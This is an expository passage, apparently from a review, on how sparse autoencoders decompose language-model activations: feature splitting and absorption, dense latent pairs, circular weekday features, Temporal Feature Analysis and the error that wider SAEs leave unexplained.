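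Matryoshka SAEs also assume that the network's features form a hierarchy. Shi and colleagues note that the nested groups impose this hierarchy in advance, so they can't establish that the model uses one. The assumption may have helped Matryoshka SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged most of the features in trees. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn the same latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

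Other proposals change the dictionary, the encoder or the objective. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy into the dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit as its encoder, which reconstructed well but recovered features poorly on SynthSAEBench. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the sparsity objective treating each input separately. It adds a penalty for inconsistency between inputs and reports less of both problems at a similar reconstruction error.

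Researchers can also try to predict when the objective will merge features. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family of k active child features that share a parent direction, where each child differs from the shared direction by an amount α. One shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of kα², while k separate latents cost kλ and leave none. The two costs are equal when

λ = α²k/(k − 1).

Above this value, using the shared latent gives a lower loss, and the differences between the children disappear. For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children and about 0.28 with ten. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, but here the general latent replaces the specific ones, the reverse of the "short" example.

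### Whether split latents match structure in the network

Some splitting may be correct. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for tokens that begin with a lowercase l. They don't consider this a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail can be useful. If later layers treat capital and lowercase letters differently, two latents describe the network better than one. Cunningham and colleagues similarly interpreted several latents for apostrophes in different contexts as finer units of meaning.

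But splitting can also occur when there is no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents. This held for every penalty weight up to about 7 and was not due to a shortage of data. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found a two-valued property, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious meaning in common.

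A feature may have several dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that SAEs can slightly reduce their loss by covering such a feature with many latents. These latents follow real variation in the network, but they are not separate features, and they may use up capacity needed to represent rarer features.

Comparisons between dictionaries suggest that much of the detail in large SAEs recombines coarser parts. Bussmann and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues' finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of the larger one's latents represent new concepts. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 SAE. With about four active latents per column, it explained 55% of the columns' variance. In similar earlier work, a latent for "Einstein" split into parts such as "German",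 "physicist" and "starts with E". These tests analysed only the decoder columns, so they can't show whether the network uses the parts or the whole.

Interventions on the network can address that question. If split latents are separate features, changing one should have effects that changing another does not. Shi and colleagues found no study that had established this for the split latents in GPT-2 Small. The experiment on "short" is evidence against separate features, since the model used the "starts with S" component inside a latent for a single word. Merged latents need the same kind of test, because a network may itself combine features that usually occur together, and a latent that mixes them would then be correct. In the animal and dog example, the test would be whether later layers read "animal" along the same direction from dog tokens as from cat tokens.

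## Features that are always on, curved or slow to change

Absorption and hedging can distort an SAE's dictionary even when every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions. Some parts of an activation may not fit that description. A language model could represent something on nearly every token, such as the token's position in its sentence. It could also represent the values of one variable along a curve, or carry the same information through hundreds of tokens.

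### Latents that fire on a tenth of all tokens

SAE training rewards sparse codes, but trained SAEs still contain some latents that fire often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Their counts imply that the SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B has about 105 dense latents out of 16,384, or less than 1% of the dictionary. Because each fires on more than 10% of tokens, a token activates at least ten of them on average.

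Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artefact of training. They trained an SAE on the last layer, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and trained a new SAE on the activations with that subspace removed. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

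So the dense latents depend on something in those directions. If training produced a certain number of dense latents whatever the data, the new SAE would have had them too. The test doesn't show that each dense latent is a feature of the network, because many sparse features crowded into a few directions could have the same effect. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of this kind.

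They found plausible roles for fewer than half of the dense latents. These are the main ones:

| What the latents track | Where they occur | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, text throughout | Rank correlation above 0.4 with that distance |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers | Word class predicts when the latent fires |
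| The topic that is current in this particular text | Middle layers | Steering changes the topic of the continuation |
| How spread out the model's prediction is | Last layer | Removing one pair of latents makes predictions more confident |
| The first letter of the next token | Last layer | At least 90 of the 100 tokens affected most share a letter |

Position is the easiest case to accept, since a model needs it on every token to judge whether a full stop is due. The topic latents are stranger because they distinguish different topics in different texts. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and health care from press conferences in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with this pair and asked a second model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The answer was "unclear" 4% of the time when the examples came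 from the same text and 71% of the time when they came from other texts. A label for such a latent would be wrong in most contexts, even if the latent always has the same function, perhaps marking which of two topics is current.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly opposite to theirs. Dorrell shows that the sparse objective is enough to produce such pairs.

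Suppose that position in a sentence is spread evenly from 0 to 10 along a single direction. If the SAE's constant offset is 0, one latent can represent every position, with an average activation of 5. If the offset is 5, the SAE needs one latent for positions above 5 and another pointing the opposite way for positions below 5, but their activations add up to 2.5 on average. Both reconstruct the data exactly, so an L1 penalty favours the two latents because their total activation is lower.

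The best offset is the median, because it minimizes the average distance to a set of numbers. If a variable is zero on more than half of all tokens, its median is zero and one latent is enough. Otherwise the median lies inside the range and the variable needs two latents. Dorrell proves that a third latent never helps, even when some values form a distant cluster. Because the offset is the median, each latent in a pair fires on at most 50% of tokens, which matches the 10 to 50% that researchers have observed.

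The proof covers one-dimensional data and an L1 penalty, while the Gemma Scope SAEs penalise the number of active latents. A pair still has an advantage under that penalty, because both latents can stay off with little error when a value is close to the offset, and more values usually lie close to the median than close to an extreme.

Sun's and Dorrell's explanations are compatible, since the network can make a variable dense and the SAE's objective can then split it into two opposite latents. Such a pair should therefore count as one feature, which an SAE with signed codes could represent with a single latent.

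### Whether ICA could find dense features

ICA doesn't need sparse sources, so it might work for dense features. For example, position in a text of fixed length would be uniformly distributed, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2, which is far enough from zero for FastICA to find it.

Ordinary ICA allows at most one source per dimension, but dense features may fall within this limit. The 105 dense latents span at most 105 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues' small network stopped using superposition when its features were always active. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found no superposition in networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and suggests this is because the tasks' inputs aren't sparse. However, it measured superposition by counting the effective number of latents in an SAE, which is a doubtful way to count features that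 aren't sparse.

The sparse features are a bigger problem because they overlap with the dense directions, and no linear projection can remove thousands of them at once. Suppose a projection contains an evenly spread feature, which has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and interference from sparse features. If the interference has the same variance as the feature and an excess kurtosis of 1.2, the two contributions cancel and the projection has an excess kurtosis of zero. An algorithm that looks for extreme kurtosis would miss it.

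Dense features can also be correlated. Latents that track position in the sentence tend to track position in the paragraph too, because a new paragraph starts a new sentence. ICA's components are always uncorrelated, so it can't return both positions unchanged. It also can't separate dense features that are Gaussian.

Liu and Han's audit of ICA components gives little sign of dense features. The few components that responded mainly to position had heavy tails, and none of the components with the lowest kurtosis had a clear label.

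ICA might be more promising inside the dense subspace. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without pointing along the features in it, because they fire together so often that many combinations reconstruct the data equally well. Independence might help in choosing between these combinations, where sparsity helps little. One could subtract what the sparse latents explain, project the rest onto the dense subspace and run ICA there.

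### Days of the week on a circle

A single latent has one direction and one strength, so it suits a quantity that varies along a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found features that seem to need two dimensions. They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder columns and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle when reconstructed from one group, and the months did the same when reconstructed from another.

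They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. To test for independence, they rotate the axes of a plane and look for the angle at which the two coordinates share the least information. This is ICA in two dimensions, and a feature passes the test if ICA can't find independent coordinates for it. When points are spread evenly around a unit circle, for example, their coordinates are uncorrelated but strongly dependent, because the squares always add up to one. The excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, so ICA can't use kurtosis to choose the axes.

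The models also use the circle to answer questions about days. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

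### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius one, and an SAE covers the circle with n latents whose directions are equally spaced. If only one latent can be active at a time, the reconstruction error is largest when the feature lies halfway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of π/n to each. The best reconstruction from either latent leaves out the part of the feature perpendicular to that latent's direction. This part has length sin(π/n), so the squared error is sin²(π/n).

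| Latents | Worst squared error, one active | Average squared error, one active | Highest L1 norm, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.0096 | 0.0032 | 1.005 |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter but never to zero, so there is no correct number of latents. If two neighbouring latents can be active together, four latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. With n latents, the L1 norm of the activations for a point halfway between two neighbouring directions is then 1/cos(π/n), which also falls as n grows. An L1 penalty therefore always favours more latents, though the benefit of adding each one shrinks.

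This argument assumes that the feature takes every position on the circle. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that it does for weekdays, since phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this more thoroughly and concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

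In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

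Gupta and colleagues also moved activations steadily around the circle at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. An earlier study had reported smooth changes, but they could reproduce these only by intervening close to the output. They also took tens of thousands of passages that end in a weekday and replaced the weekday with each of the other six. After they subtracted the effect of the preceding text, the activations formed seven clusters with few points between them.

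If they are right, seven latents could represent the weekdays exactly and an eighth would add nothing. The days would fit the sparse model well, as seven features that share two dimensions and never occur together. The angles between the decoder columns would show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, but the code alone would not. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are a discrete concept, so colour or temperature may behave differently.

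### How SAEs divide up a curved feature

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that ages, temperatures and colours also lie on curved surfaces in a language model. The paper describes two ways an SAE can represent such a surface. A small group of latents can span the subspace that contains it and fire together at every point, or many latents can each cover a small patch. In artificial data with known surfaces, SAEs came closest to the first solution with about four active latents. With more active latents, and in real models, SAEs mixed the two solutions, so several redundant latents fired at each point and none had a clear meaning.

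Bhalla and colleagues suggest that repeated training runs could find different latents because many sets of patches cover a surface equally well. This explanation is too weak for a circle if both runs place the same number of equally spaced latents on it, and that number is at least four. Every latent in one run is then within 45 degrees of a latent in the other, so their cosine is at least 0.7, which is enough for Paulo and Belrose to count them as shared. Runs can differ more on surfaces with more dimensions, or when they place different numbers of latents on the same circle.

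Separate patches of a surface belong to one feature, so researchers have to find the latents that go together. Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity, which can miss some of them. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a model of which latents tend to fire together and which tend not to. On the artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true surfaces.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* calculates when curved features take up latents that could otherwise represent rare features. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature represented by n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the best solution assigns most of its latents to common curved features. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million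 features.

For a circle with one active latent, β is 2 because the error falls as n^(−2), where n is the number of latents spread evenly around the circle. This is well above the α of 0.5 in the simulation, so a circle would not take up most of the dictionary. On a surface with D dimensions, the distance between n evenly spread latents shrinks as n^(−1/D), so β is 2/D. With an α of 0.5, a surface would need more than four dimensions to take up most of the dictionary.

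The same study found that SAEs stopped covering a surface with more and more latents when the feature also varied in strength. This is probably because the simple encoder makes a latent fire when the activation's projection onto the latent's direction exceeds a threshold. If strengths range from 0.5 to 2, a latent that fires on the weakest points in its own direction also fires on the strongest points up to 75 degrees away, so it can't cover just a small patch. The weekday circle varies in strength, so this limit may apply to language models.

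### Features that persist from token to token

Text has an order, but an SAE's training loss ignores it. The loss adds up a separate error and penalty for each token, so shuffling all the tokens would not change it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, restate this in terms of probability. As with the Laplace prior, one can read the penalty R as the negative logarithm of a prior on the codes. For a text of T tokens,

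exp(−λ(R(z₁) + … + R(z_T))) = exp(−λR(z₁)) · … · exp(−λR(z_T)).

The prior is a product of identical factors, one per token, so it treats the codes as independent over time. It also implies that the number of active latents has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

In two language models, Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the main directions of up to 100 preceding ones and recovered as much as 80% of its variance. The projection uses the current activation to choose the weights, so this is not quite a prediction. They also found that the activations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, grew with position in the text. A fixed number of active latents could therefore be enough early in a text but too few later.

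An SAE's codes can be correlated across tokens even though the prior treats them as independent. In a French text, a "French" latent can fire on every token because it helps reconstruct each activation on its own. But the loss doesn't reward this consistency, so if two codes fit an activation about equally well, an SAE may switch between them from one token to the next.

Signal separation algorithms such as SOBI use persistence to identify sources. Suppose two Gaussian sources have variance one and correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with their own previous values. After whitening, a projection that gives the sources weights q₁ and q₂ has a correlation of 0.9q₁² + 0.1q₂² with its previous value. This is highest along the first source and lowest along the second, so the order of the samples identifies directions that their distribution alone can't. SOBI could in theory separate dense Gaussian features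 that ICA can't, if the features persist for different lengths of time and don't outnumber the dimensions.

### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues built persistence into a new kind of SAE, which they call Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens explain and a part that is new:

1. An attention layer combines information from the preceding activations into a code for the predictable part. The current activation influences how much weight each earlier one gets.
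2. The decoder turns this code into a vector, which the method subtracts from the current activation.
3. An ordinary SAE encoder computes a sparse code for the remainder, using the same dictionary.

Only the code for the new part has to be sparse, so the method can represent slow or dense information without using up the limited number of active latents.

They trained it on Gemma 2 2B's activations for a billion tokens. To check the split, they divided the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves with equal energy. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between tokens in each code matched those in each half.

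| | Standard SAEs | Predictable part | New part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the slow half | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Similarity to the fast half | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The predictable codes were similar for tokens in the same event of a story and different across events, while standard SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by the words themselves. The predictable codes for sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb, were also similar to those for unambiguous versions of the same sentences.

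Temporal Feature Analysis was designed to separate slow from fast information, so its success at this is unsurprising. But the comparison also shows that standard SAE codes reflect the slow information less well. The split didn't improve reconstruction. On web text, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The split also doesn't solve the identification problem for slow features, because the predictable code isn't sparse and many other codes could produce the same vector.

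### The error that wider SAEs leave

If some structure in activations doesn't suit sparse linear codes, adding latents should eventually stop helping. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on SAEs with about 60 active latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With W latents, the unexplained share of the variance followed the formula

0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317).

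This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. If the trend continues, no number of latents would bring it below 18.6%.

They then tried to predict the error vector from the activation with a linear map. Depending on the model, layer and SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, adding its prediction to the reconstruction reduced the unexplained share to about 12.2%, whatever the number of latents. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

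Missing features are one source of linearly predictable error. If an SAE omits a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, the SAE's error is the activation's component along that direction. This applies both to dense features and to rare ones that the SAE has not yet learned. The linear part of the error shrank as SAEs grew, which suggests that some of it came from rare features.

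The simple encoder is another source of error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a search for better codes with the same number of active latents. The projected error floor fell from 18.6% to 13.6% of the variance, while the part that a linear map could not predict hardly changed, from 12.2% to 11.7%. The remaining linearly predictable error in the widest SAEs would fall from 6.4% of the variance to 1.9%, so dense directions that SAEs omit entirely can account for little of the variance.

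Curved features would mostly show up in the nonlinear part of the error. On a circle covered by eight latents, with one active at a time, the error points one way just before each latent's direction and the other way just after it, so a linear map can predict only 5% of the error's variance. But the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the number of latents grew 64-fold. If the number of latents on a circle had grown that much, the error would have fallen about 4,000-fold. On a surface with 20 dimensions, it would have fallen by only about a third. Curved features are therefore a plausible cause only if they have many dimensions or if the added latents represent other features.

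Random noise could also explain the nonlinear error. If 12% of the variance in every direction were noise that the SAE never reconstructed, a linear map could predict only 12% of that noise, and the rest would count as nonlinear error. A layer too narrow to represent its variables linearly would also leave nonlinear error.

The nonlinear error shrank when SAEs had more active latents. This fits the idea that information builds up over a text until a code with 60 entries can't hold it all. Earlier work had also found the first 200 tokens of each text easier to reconstruct, which is why Engels, Smith and Tegmark excluded them. However, more active latents would also reduce the error from curved features, and even from noise. A direct test would measure whether the nonlinear error grows with position in the text, and whether it stops growing when later tokens may activate more latents.
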